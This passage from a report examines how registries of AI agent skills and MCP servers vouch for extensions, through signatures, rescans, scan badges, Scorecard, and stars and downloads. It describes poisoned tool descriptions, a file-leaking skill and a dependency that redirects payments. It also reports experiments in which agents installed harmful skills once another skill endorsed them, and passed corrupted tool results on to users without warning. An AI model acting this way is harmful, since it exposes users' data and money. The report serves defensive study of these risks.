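A digital signature can show that an outsider has altered a skill, but the publisher of postmark-mcp released both the harmless and the harmful versions and could have signed them all. Users could have detected the impersonation from the signature only if they had known to look for Postmark's own. npm's build provenance has a similar limit, since the malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance records.

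A signature on a skill's folder also doesn't cover what the skill loads from elsewhere. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a skill that pays an invoice using a second skill for bank transfers. The user approves one payment to a particular supplier. The second skill then updates itself and changes the recipient. The invoice skill's files haven't changed, so its signature is still valid, but the money goes to someone else.

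Zhu and Wang propose a system that records the exact version of every component involved when the user approves a payment. Immediately before the payment, the system checks the components again and compares the payment with what the user authorised. If anything important has changed, it refuses the payment or asks the user for new approval.

The design addresses the gap between approval and use more directly than a signature does, but it requires a complete list of the components that could affect the action. That list is difficult to compile when a skill's dependencies are described only in ordinary prose. Among 549 public skills, Zhu and Wang found none that listed its dependencies in a dedicated field. Their system also relies on remote services to report their own versions accurately. A prototype gave the expected result in all 40 prepared test cases, but the researchers have not yet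 tested it with working agents and real services.

### Rescanning and dating the badge

Rescanning can correct a badge after the files change or after a scanner is updated to detect new malware. OpenClaw announced daily ClawHub rescans for this purpose in February 2026. A daily scan of the Paperclip copies could have limited the attack to about a day, if the scanner had recognised it. Even a one-day delay matters for a popular skill, since 1.7 million installs over 22 days is an average of about 77,000 a day.

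A rescan is likely to repeat the original mistake if the scanner still can't detect the problem. VirusTotal still gave a clean result in mid-May to the skill that JFrog had exposed in March, despite ClawHub's plan for daily rescans. A rescan also misses a change to an outside page if the scanner reads only the skill's folder. A scanner could open the page or run the skill in a test environment, but the result would apply only to the page's contents at that moment.

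Frequent scans with a language model can also be expensive. At the prices Yang and colleagues measured for skill-vetter, scanning about 65,000 ClawHub listings every day for a year would cost roughly $27,000 with Qwen3.6 and $12 million with GPT-5.4. A registry could avoid most of this cost by scanning only skills whose hash had changed, but it would then miss changes in outside content. Language models sometimes give different verdicts on identical files, so a change from pass to warning doesn't necessarily mean the skill has changed.

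If a rescan finds a problem, the registry can change the badge and block new downloads. But the skill remains on the computers of people who already installed it, and they may never visit the listing again. Zenity Labs warned that copies of the malicious Paperclip instructions could remain on users' machines and in other repositories after the removal. A warning would have to reach the host application to protect those users.

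A more informative badge would give the date of the scan, the scanner's version and the hash of the files it read. The host application could check the installed files against that hash and tell the user if they didn't match. ClawHub already shows scan results in each skill's version history. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found no version information in the other registries it examined, so their users would have had trouble matching a result to a particular version.

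Version numbers alone are a weak guide to what has changed. *Inside the Skill Market* found that some ClawHub skills had been released many times with essentially the same content. A hash would show whether the files had changed, and a date would show when the scanner read them. Neither would have warned people using AIR's skill, because its files stayed the same while the page they pointed to changed.

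## Do stars, downloads and repository health scores help?

Besides scan results, users can often see how popular an extension is and how well its developers maintain it. ClawHub shows stars and downloads, skills.sh shows installs, and an extension developed on GitHub has a public history of edits and releases. These repository health signals can be reassuring, but most don't require anyone to have read the extension.

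People star a project to show appreciation or to bookmark it. Download counts include automated downloads and repeat downloads by the same user. Repository health scores are more elaborate, and the best documented is OpenSSF Scorecard.

### How OpenSSF Scorecard works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a cross-industry group, launched Scorecard in November 2020 to help people decide how far to trust an open-source project. OpenSSF runs it every week on about a million projects. Scorecard has 18 standard checks, each of which gives a score from 0 to 10. The overall score is an average in which riskier matters have more weight:

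| Risk level | Weight | What the checks look for |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | No dangerous patterns in automated build workflows |
| High | 7.5 | Code review, protected branches, recent maintenance, no known unfixed vulnerabilities, a tool for updating dependencies, signed releases, limited permissions for build tokens, no compiled files |
| Medium | 5 | A security policy, fixed versions of dependencies, automated code analysis, fuzzing (testing with large numbers of generated inputs), automated publishing |
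| Low | 2.5 | A licence, automated tests, contributors from several organisations, an OpenSSF best-practices badge |

If Scorecard can't reach a conclusion on a check, it marks the result as inconclusive so that it doesn't lower the overall score.

OpenSSF's *Build better security habits, one test at a time* lists malicious packages and malicious maintainers among the threats these practices can guard against. During code review, for example, a second person may notice a harmful change. This protects users if the reviewer is honest, but not if the attacker owns the project. None of the 18 checks evaluates the instructions for agents in tool descriptions or SKILL.md files.

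### A high score for a malicious server

Suppose an attacker publishes the calculator server whose poisoned tool description steals the user's notes. The attacker works alone but keeps the repository in good order, so each check gives either 10 or 0:

| Risk level | Checks scoring 10 | Checks scoring 0 | Total score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | None | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| High | 7 | Code review | 70 × 7.5 = 525 |
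| Medium | 4 | Fuzzing | 40 × 5 = 200 |
| Low | 2 | Contributors, best-practices badge | 20 × 2.5 = 50 |

The weights of the 18 checks add up to 105, so the overall score is 875 ÷ 105, or 8.3 out of 10. If the attacker replaced the poisoned description with an honest one, the score would still be 8.3. The maintenance check tests whether a project is at least 90 days old, which counts against attackers who have just created a repository. But a 0 on that check would lower this server's score only to 7.6.

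A genuine MCP server can score lower than the invented malicious one. In May 2026, OpenSSF (2026) gave Powertools MCP, an open-source server, an overall score of 7.8, with 10 for maintenance and 0 for code review. OpenSSF warns that projects can reach the same total in different ways, and that the total "tells you nothing about what individual behaviors" a repository has.

A text-only skill may get some points because it has little to check. File Summariser, the skill that leaks the user's file, has no compiled files and no software dependencies with known vulnerabilities, so it should do well on the checks for both.

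The score also describes the repository, which may differ from what the user installs. When someone enters an npm package name, Scorecard uses it only to find the linked repository. If an attacker published a malicious version directly to npm, the score would therefore not change. If a repository contains 50 skills, they all share one score, even if only one is malicious.

### Whether higher scores go with better security

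Studies of ordinary packages have given conflicting answers. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, examined 2,422 npm and PyPI packages with reported vulnerabilities. Each extra point on Scorecard was associated with about 0.5 more vulnerabilities, although they had expected fewer. The score explained only about 4% of the variation in vulnerability counts, and models based on the individual practices explained at most 12%.

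This doesn't mean that good practices make software less safe. The packages were heavily used, averaging 72 million downloads, and people find more flaws in software they examine more closely. The study did not control for popularity, and it compared current scores with every vulnerability reported over a package's lifetime.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, corrected several of these problems. They studied 146,951 npm repositories and counted only vulnerabilities that were still open, including those in each project's dependencies. They also accounted for each project's age, size, downloads, dependencies and contributors. This time, projects with higher scores tended to have fewer vulnerabilities and more up-to-date dependencies.

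The size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper reports 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point of Scorecard's total score, but the type of model it used measures proportional changes. Part of the link between scores and vulnerabilities may also arise because the total includes a check for known vulnerabilities. Individual practices give some independent support, since four of the five most informative ones were associated with fewer vulnerabilities. The fifth, code review, was associated with more, perhaps because reviewers find flaws that would otherwise go unreported.

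The results for repair times were mixed. About 22,000 projects had enough data to measure how long they kept using a vulnerable dependency after a fix was available. A simple regression linked higher scores to faster repairs, but when Zahan and Williams matched projects with similar characteristics, those with higher scores took about 75 days longer. Good practices tended to help larger, newer and more popular projects, while smaller and older ones were slower to make repairs.

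Both studies measured known vulnerabilities, which are mostly accidental. Developers who review code and update dependencies probably make fewer mistakes, but that isn't evidence about developers who intend harm.

Low scores are also too common to be much of a warning. About 90% of the repositories that Zahan and Williams studied scored 3.6 or less, and 86.7% got 0 for maintenance. A registry that flagged every extension with a low score would probably flag most of its legitimate ones.

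Possible security flaws in code are widespread in MCP servers too. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) ran automated code analysers on 222 Python servers from GitHub and reported at least one weakness in 191 of them (86.0%). Kraishan's manual checks showed that many such warnings can be wrong.

### Which npm badges carried information

npm developers were putting badges on their own project pages long before skill registries showed scan results. In *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (2018), Trockman, Zhou and colleagues studied 294,941 npm packages, 46% of which had at least one badge. They asked whether packages with a badge had more of the quality it suggested.

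Some badges showed the result of an analysis, such as whether the software had passed its tests. Others showed a fact that was easy to find elsewhere, such as the version number, or a claim that nobody had checked. The researchers expected badges based on analysis to be more reliable, because a developer usually has to do some work to earn them.

| Badge | What it is based on | What the study found |
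|---|---|---|
| Build status or test coverage | Automated tests | 93.5% of packages with such a badge had tests, compared with 61% of all packages |
| Dependency status | A comparison with the latest versions | The odds that all dependencies were up to date were 27% higher |
| Version, licence or coding style | A lookup or an unchecked statement | Weaker links with quality, perhaps because developers add badges while tidying a project |
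| Support chat | Mostly an unchecked link | Developers took 30% longer to close reported issues |

The support result comes from only 826 packages, and some of their developers may have answered questions in the chat instead.

Even the better badges varied in how much they added to what users could already see. A model using public information such as stars and downloads explained 4.4% of the variation in whether a package had tests, and adding badges raised this to 22.6%. Badges raised the variation explained in whether dependencies were up to date only from 17.3% to 17.4%.

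Trockman and colleagues recorded only whether a package had a badge, so a badge showing poor test coverage counted the same as one showing good coverage. A badge can also be accurate but irrelevant to the risk. The malicious calculator server could have an accurate badge showing that it passes all its tests, because it does add numbers correctly.

### Fake stars on GitHub

Stars are easier to fake than test results, and sellers offer them in batches. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for fake stars. Its tool, StarScout, looked for accounts that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred many of the same repositories within short periods.

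StarScout found about six million suspected fake stars. Fake accounts sometimes star popular projects to look normal, so a repository with suspicious stars may not have bought them. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up more than half of the stars in at least one month and more than a tenth of the total. This left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

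He and colleagues tested StarScout on a known malware campaign that relied on fake stars, and it found 81% of the campaign's repositories. They could not directly measure false positives, since nobody outside GitHub can prove that a particular star is fake. But by January 2025, 90% of the repositories they had identified were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. This suggests that most of the detections were right.

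The problem grew quickly in 2024 and peaked in July, when about one in six repositories that gained 50 or more stars that month had a suspected fake-star campaign. Most of these repositories were active for less than ten days. Judging by their names, many posed as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers believe most of those were spreading malware. Among the surviving repositories that the researchers read and categorised, AI projects were the second-largest group after spam and phishing.

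Only 229 of the 18,617 repositories were linked to packages published in registries, and about 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. Fake stars also attracted little lasting attention. A 1% rise in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% rise in real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars. After two months, the association turned negative.

The study ended before Anthropic introduced skills and covers stars on GitHub, not ClawHub, so it doesn't estimate how many agent extensions have fake stars. It does show that people who spread malware already use stars to make it look trustworthy. The researchers advise against relying on star counts alone for important decisions. Socket, one of the companies whose audits appear on skills.sh, worked with them to warn its customers about packages with suspected fake stars.

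### Stars and downloads on ClawHub

Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of the 65,175 skills listed on ClawHub in June 2026 had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had any comments. By then, ClawHub had also stopped showing the text of comments.

Having no stars is therefore normal for a skill and a poor warning sign. Skills without feedback also showed evidence of fewer kinds of privilege, such as running commands or using the network, with an average of 2.3 compared with 2.9 for skills with at least one comment.

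Downloads vary more. The median listing had 515, while the top 1% of listings accounted for 21% of all downloads and the top 10% for 47%.

Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven simple features, including downloads and stars, predicted which listings would still be visible later. The table shows four of them. Values run from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the feature was more common or higher among listings that stayed visible.

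| Feature | Archived sample from March | All June listings | June listings created by 20 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of downloads | −0.19 | 0.20 | −0.35 |
| Has stars | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.21 |
| Has several versions | 0.38 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Has scripts | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

None of the seven features was a reliable predictor. Listings with more downloads were more likely to stay visible among all June listings, but more likely to disappear among the older ones. A score built from such features in one month could be misleading the next, and Xiong and Zhang warn registries against writing these features permanently into their rules.

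Almost all the June listings (97.54%) were still visible three weeks later. Even a reliable predictor of visibility would not have measured safety, because a malicious skill stays visible if nobody removes it, as happened with those Unit 42 found, and an honest developer may withdraw a harmless one.

Popularity has also failed to protect users on other registries, as the malicious Paperclip copies on the skills.sh trending list showed.

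### What these signals are good for

Health signals are more useful for the problems they were designed to measure, such as neglect. An MCP server that nobody has updated for a year may depend on software with known flaws and may have no maintainer left to fix new ones. Scorecard's maintenance and vulnerability checks can help users spot this. A lack of recent edits means less for a text-only skill, because many skills never change after creation and a short set of instructions may already be finished.

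Individual checks are usually more helpful than the total score. Someone worried about attackers taking over a trusted project could look at the checks for code review, branch protection and build workflow safety. Attackers got into TanStack's build system through weaknesses of the general kind that Scorecard's most heavily weighted check looks for.

Download counts can help a registry decide what to review first. On ClawHub, reviewing the 650 or so most downloaded skills would cover about a fifth of all downloads, and the top 6,500 would cover nearly half. A registry that does this uses download counts to estimate how many people a malicious skill could harm, without treating them as evidence that the skill is safe. Attackers would also have less reason to inflate download counts, since a skill with more downloads would get a human review sooner.

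## Do people and agents trust badges too much?

A user trusts a badge too much when it raises their confidence by more than its error rates justify. Some increase is usually reasonable. In Xiong and Zhang's audit, for example, a pass from the LLM-based scanner lowered the chance that a skill had a problem from 39% to 23%. A user who saw the pass and estimated that chance at 20% would be giving the badge about the right weight, while an estimate of 2% would give it far too much.

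To show that people trust a badge too much, researchers have to know how often it is wrong and how much it changes what people believe or do. They have measured the error rates of many scanners but have much less evidence about how users respond to badges.

### How well people recognise malicious MCP servers

Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, submitted a test server to the MCP registries Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. The server contained a harmless stand-in for malicious code, and its documentation said that it simulated malicious behaviour. All three registries accepted it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use".

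The code did no harm, so a scanner that read only the code might have found nothing to report. But anyone who read the documentation would have seen a reason to stop. The test shows that Glama's label did not reflect the documentation, though one server is too few to estimate an error rate.

The researchers then built an imitation registry with 13 servers, four of them malicious, and recruited 20 people, mostly developers, researchers and students. Each participant chose servers for a travel-planning agent without knowing that any were malicious. They chose about three each, and 15 of the 20 chose at least one malicious server. Someone picking three of the 13 at random would have a 71% chance of including a malicious one, so the participants did about as well as chance.

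Song and colleagues next told the participants that four of the servers were malicious and asked which ones. Eight people found none and one found all four. Participants found 1.15 on average, slightly fewer than the 1.23 expected from naming four servers at random, although some may have named fewer than four. The six people who worked in security found 2.2 on average, compared with 0.7 for everyone else. Most participants relied on reading the source code, and even some with security experience knew little about attacks through tool descriptions.

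The study did not vary the badges that people saw, so it shows poor detection but not whether people gave badges too much weight. The follow-up interviews give some reason to suspect that they did. At least 14 participants said that star ratings, verified icons and a platform's security assurances could increase their trust or make them less careful. But self-reports can't establish how large that effect is, or whether it is larger than the badges justify.

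### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment that randomly varied scan badges on agent extensions or software packages. The closest experiment varied signs of popularity. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) arranged extra GitHub stars for 100 Python packages, chosen at random from 622 that had just appeared on PyPI. They asked people they knew to star all 100 and bought 50 more stars for each of 25. The typical package gained 69 stars among those 25 and 20 among the other 75.

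The extra stars had no detectable effect on downloads over the following five months. In a second experiment, the researchers used a script to raise the typical download count of a random set of packages from about 20 to 100, again with no detectable effect.

These results are weak evidence against the idea that developers install whatever looks popular. The increases were small, and because the packages were new and little used, few people may have seen the numbers. Shen and colleagues also point out that their experiments could not detect a very small effect, even though a single company installing malware could matter a great deal. Users may also reasonably take a scan result more seriously than a star count.

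Incidents cannot replace an experiment that tests whether people trust badges too much. According to TechRadar, Koi found that 18 malicious browser extensions had spread spyware to 2.3 million users despite carrying a "Verified" label. Nobody knows how many of those users noticed the label, or would have installed the extension without it.

Researchers could directly test whether people trust badges too much by showing them the same listings with a pass, a warning or no badge, assigned at random, and asking how likely each extension is to be harmful. They could then compare the change in people's estimates with the change that the scanner's error rates justify.

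### Trust seals on websites

Websites had a similar problem in the 2000s. Organisations such as TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold seals that sites could display to show they met certain standards, mainly about privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million popular sites with and without these seals, using data from January 2006. He judged which sites were trustworthy using automated tests by the company SiteAdvisor, which signed up to sites to count the junk mail they sent and installed their downloads to look for spyware.

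| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

A seal should increase a user's trust only if trustworthy sites receive it more often than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal did not meet this condition, so any extra trust it produced was unjustified. Edelman argues that dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and that TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants reported about themselves. TRUSTe also earned its fees from the sites it certified. The share of certified sites that were untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, with past members judged by their later behaviour.

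People seem to have trusted such seals. Hundreds of companies paid to renew TRUSTe's certification each year, and Edelman cites research showing that sellers on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers if they had a seal. Together with the error rates, this is good evidence that people trusted the seals too much, though the price research came from a different setting.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make at least one change first. Edelman acknowledged that SiteAdvisor's tests differed from TRUSTe's rules, which did not cover spyware or how much email a site sent, but he argued that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He also disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

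BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and the sites it certified did better, although 287 sites are too few to rule out chance. Its approach was slow, and it had issued only 631 privacy seals. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

ClawHub scans every skill without waiting for publishers to apply, so dubious publishers are less likely to be overrepresented among those with a badge. But users are just as likely to mistake a narrow check for a general one.

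### The browser padlock

The padlock in a browser's address bar is a more familiar example. It meant that the connection to the website was encrypted, so outsiders couldn't read what the user sent. A fraudulent site can use encryption too.

Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 Chrome users to test how the padlock affected trust (*It builds trust with the customers*). Each person saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon, chosen at random. Of those shown the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with an order, compared with 53% for the settings icon and 50% for no icon.

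Some of this difference is reasonable. People who know the padlock may take its absence to mean that the connection is not encrypted, which is a good reason not to enter a card number. But only 11% of respondents understood that the padlock referred only to the connection. Another 59% expected an encrypted connection and other protections, and 30% expected only other protections, such as safety from phishing.

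Among people who had mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it considered the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. The researchers did not assign people to these groups at random, so other differences may have contributed to the gap. Still, this comparison comes closer to showing that people trust the padlock too much than its overall effect does, because it singles out people who read more into the icon than it meant.

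The survey probably exaggerates how much people think about such marks, because it asked them to consider whether the shop was trustworthy. Even with that prompt, only 44% of those who saw the padlock mentioned it.

Google later decided to replace the padlock in Chrome with a version of the settings icon, TechSpot reported. By then, more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used encryption, so a padlock was normal. Similarly, a "Pass" on most of a registry's listings does little to distinguish one extension from another.

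### Agents that accept endorsements

Agents can choose and install extensions too. Xie and colleagues tested whether an endorsement would persuade an agent to install a harmful skill in a simulated marketplace. In one condition the agent considered the installation without any endorsement. In the other, a skill that appeared to carry out security reviews had already endorsed it. Each of five models made 401 decisions in each condition:

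| Model | Installed without endorsement | Installed with endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 101 (25.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 387 (96.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 22 (5.5%) | 392 (97.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 401 (100%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0 | 401 (100%) |

This effect is much larger than any found in the studies of people. The agents had no information about the reviewing skill's accuracy, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much weight its endorsement deserved. But two models went from never installing the harmful skills to always installing them when the reviewing skill endorsed them, which is hard to justify unless the reviewer almost never makes mistakes.

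The endorsement came from another skill, not from a registry's badge. An agent might trust a badge less, or more if it regards the registry as an authority. The experiment included only harmful skills, so it does not show whether endorsements help agents accept good ones.

Other experiments suggest that agents trust what they read too readily. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes tests in which researchers corrupted the results of web searches, code and subordinate agents. Agents often adopted the wrong answer, even when they had given the right one without the tool. Some questioned the result in their reasoning but still passed it on to the user without a warning.

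Using more capable models may not solve this. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that when agents were given a specialised prediction program, the stronger models followed its output more completely and missed better alternatives they could have found themselves.

### Agents that do not look for trust signals

Another study found that coding assistants almost entirely ignored signs of trustworthiness. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, prepared copies of six research software projects and asked assistants to install them. Some copies contained one or more of four trust signals:

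- a list of the software's components
- a signed release
- a build provenance record
- a statement of the project's official channels

Other copies contained a signature or provenance record from the wrong issuer, as a hijacked release might.

The main study had 1,920 trials with three models. In only nine trials (0.5%), all with Claude Sonnet 5, the assistant opened one of these signals before deciding whether to install. No assistant ran a command to check a signature or provenance record, so none could have discovered one from the wrong issuer. In a smaller test of three other models, including the more capable Claude Fable 5, an assistant opened a signal once, and none ran a check.

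In half of the main study's trials, the assistant had to request approval before each command. This made no clear difference. There were three positive cases in that half and six in the other. A script approved every request, so the study did not test what happens when a person reads a request and refuses it.

The assistants had some reason not to check the software, because the user had already chosen it and asked them to install it, and nothing in the project's files required a check. The containers also had no internet access, so most installations failed, but Shan counted the decision to install, not whether it succeeded. The study covers six projects and two ways of running an assistant, with one fixed prompt for each way, so assistants might check more often under other instructions.

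### How both findings can be true

Agents can trust an endorsement too much when they read one, yet never look for one themselves. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the endorsement was already in the text the model was working from and gave it a ready-made conclusion. In Shan's study, the assistant had to find and open the files that contained the signals, and a signature was useful only if the assistant then ran a command to check it.

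The studies also used different tasks and mostly different models, which may explain some of the contrast. Nobody has tested the same agents on both tasks.

If the explanation is right, a badge's effect on an agent depends on how the agent encounters it. A badge on a web page that the agent never opens has no effect. The same badge could be decisive if the installation tool returns it as text. An unfounded claim of approval in a skill's own description might work just as well, even though anyone could have written it, and the agent could still ignore a valid signature.

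Shan recommends building the check into the program that runs the assistant, so that it happens before every installation and leaves a record. Some of the necessary data is already available. Ringland and Bankova report in *Vibe check your vibe code! Signals for safer dependencies from deps.dev* that Google publishes security and maintenance findings about software packages through an online service and uses them in its coding tool Antigravity. Although a program can verify a signature reliably, it cannot correct a scanner's mistakes. If the program only relays a scan result to an agent that defers to it, a mistaken pass may do more harm than it would on a web page.

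### Ignoring warnings

People can also give warnings too little weight. Nine of the 20 participants in Song and colleagues' study said they stopped examining warnings and permission requests closely after using an agent a few times. Five had started letting their applications run tools without asking. Even the participant who had found all four malicious servers was among the nine. He said he would check at first and then "just approve everything by default".

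These participants were describing prompts from applications, which may appear dozens of times during one task. A registry's warning appears once, before installation, so users may pay more attention to it. But if a registry displayed SkillSpector's recommendations directly, nearly half of ClawHub's skills would carry a warning, and users would probably learn to ignore those too. *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) surveyed 75 npm developers and found that only 40% were satisfied with the available security tools, partly because of alert fatigue.

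A warning that is usually wrong can still be informative. In the earlier example of a registry with 100,000 skills, most of skill-vetter's warnings were false alarms, but a skill with a warning was still about 14 times as likely to be malicious as one chosen at random. If a similar skill has no warning, the user loses little by choosing it instead. Otherwise, the user has good reason to read the findings before deciding.

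Research on the padlock led some specialists to favour warning users about unsafe sites over marking safe ones. This works well for encryption because a browser can determine whether a connection is encrypted. A skill scanner cannot determine as reliably whether a skill is safe, so a registry that replaced its passes with warnings would avoid false reassurance but still produce false alarms.

### More informative badges

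A badge could help users give it the right weight by stating what the scanner checked and what it could not determine. The table shows how this might work for File Summariser, the skill that leaks the user's file:

| Information | Example | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Compared files with known malware; did not assess instructions" | Taking a malware scan as a judgment on the whole skill |
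| Version | The hash of the files the scanner read | Applying the result to a later version |
| Date | The day of the scan | Assuming the result is recent |
| Scanner | Its name and version, with measured error rates | Giving a weak scanner the same weight as a strong one |
| Unknown | "Instructions: not checked" | Taking a missing result as a clean one |

Xiong and Zhang follow some of these principles themselves. They treat a scanner's status as the output of "an instrument with unknown error rates". When they searched skills for signs of powerful privileges, they marked 851 as "unknown" because they could not properly read the files, rather than counting them as having no privileges.

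An explicit "unknown" status would appear fairly often. Of the 65,175 ClawHub listings in the June snapshot, 3,185 lacked a clear result from at least one of the three scanners. ClawHub already has separate statuses for pending and failed audits, but a scan can also finish without reading everything.

More detail does not always improve judgment. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also showed people Chrome's information panel, which stated that the connection was secure. Among those who had noticed the missing padlock on the page with no icon, the share who would continue with an order rose from 17% to 78%. The panel corrected a mistaken fear about the connection but gave no evidence that the shop was honest. Many people also found the certificate information helpful without understanding it. A registry's detail page could reassure users in the same way if it listed ten completed checks but omitted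 the one that mattered.

For agents, the wording of a result may matter as much as its content. In an experiment by Xie and colleagues, agents approved more than twice as many risky requests when another skill gave strongly worded advice as when it reported plain findings. The experiment did not test badges or installations, but it suggests that a registry should send agents a description of what a scanner found rather than a word such as "approved".

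*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* found that labeling sources by reliability somewhat reduced overreliance in web searches. Instructions to verify results also helped, and agents stayed nearly as accurate when the tool was right.

Confirming who is behind a claim may lead agents to trust it too much. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studied agents that coordinate other agents and see a label identifying each one. Vouching for the labels made risky advice more credible, and hiding them was the most consistent defence. A "verified publisher" mark could similarly lead an agent to trust an extension's behaviour because its publisher is known.

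Users also need to know how often a badge has been wrong. Edelman suggested that regulators require certifiers to publish the complaints they receive about certified sites. A registry could publish the number of extensions it passed and later removed as malicious. This count would be a minimum because it would leave out undiscovered attacks, but it would give users some basis for deciding how much to trust a pass.
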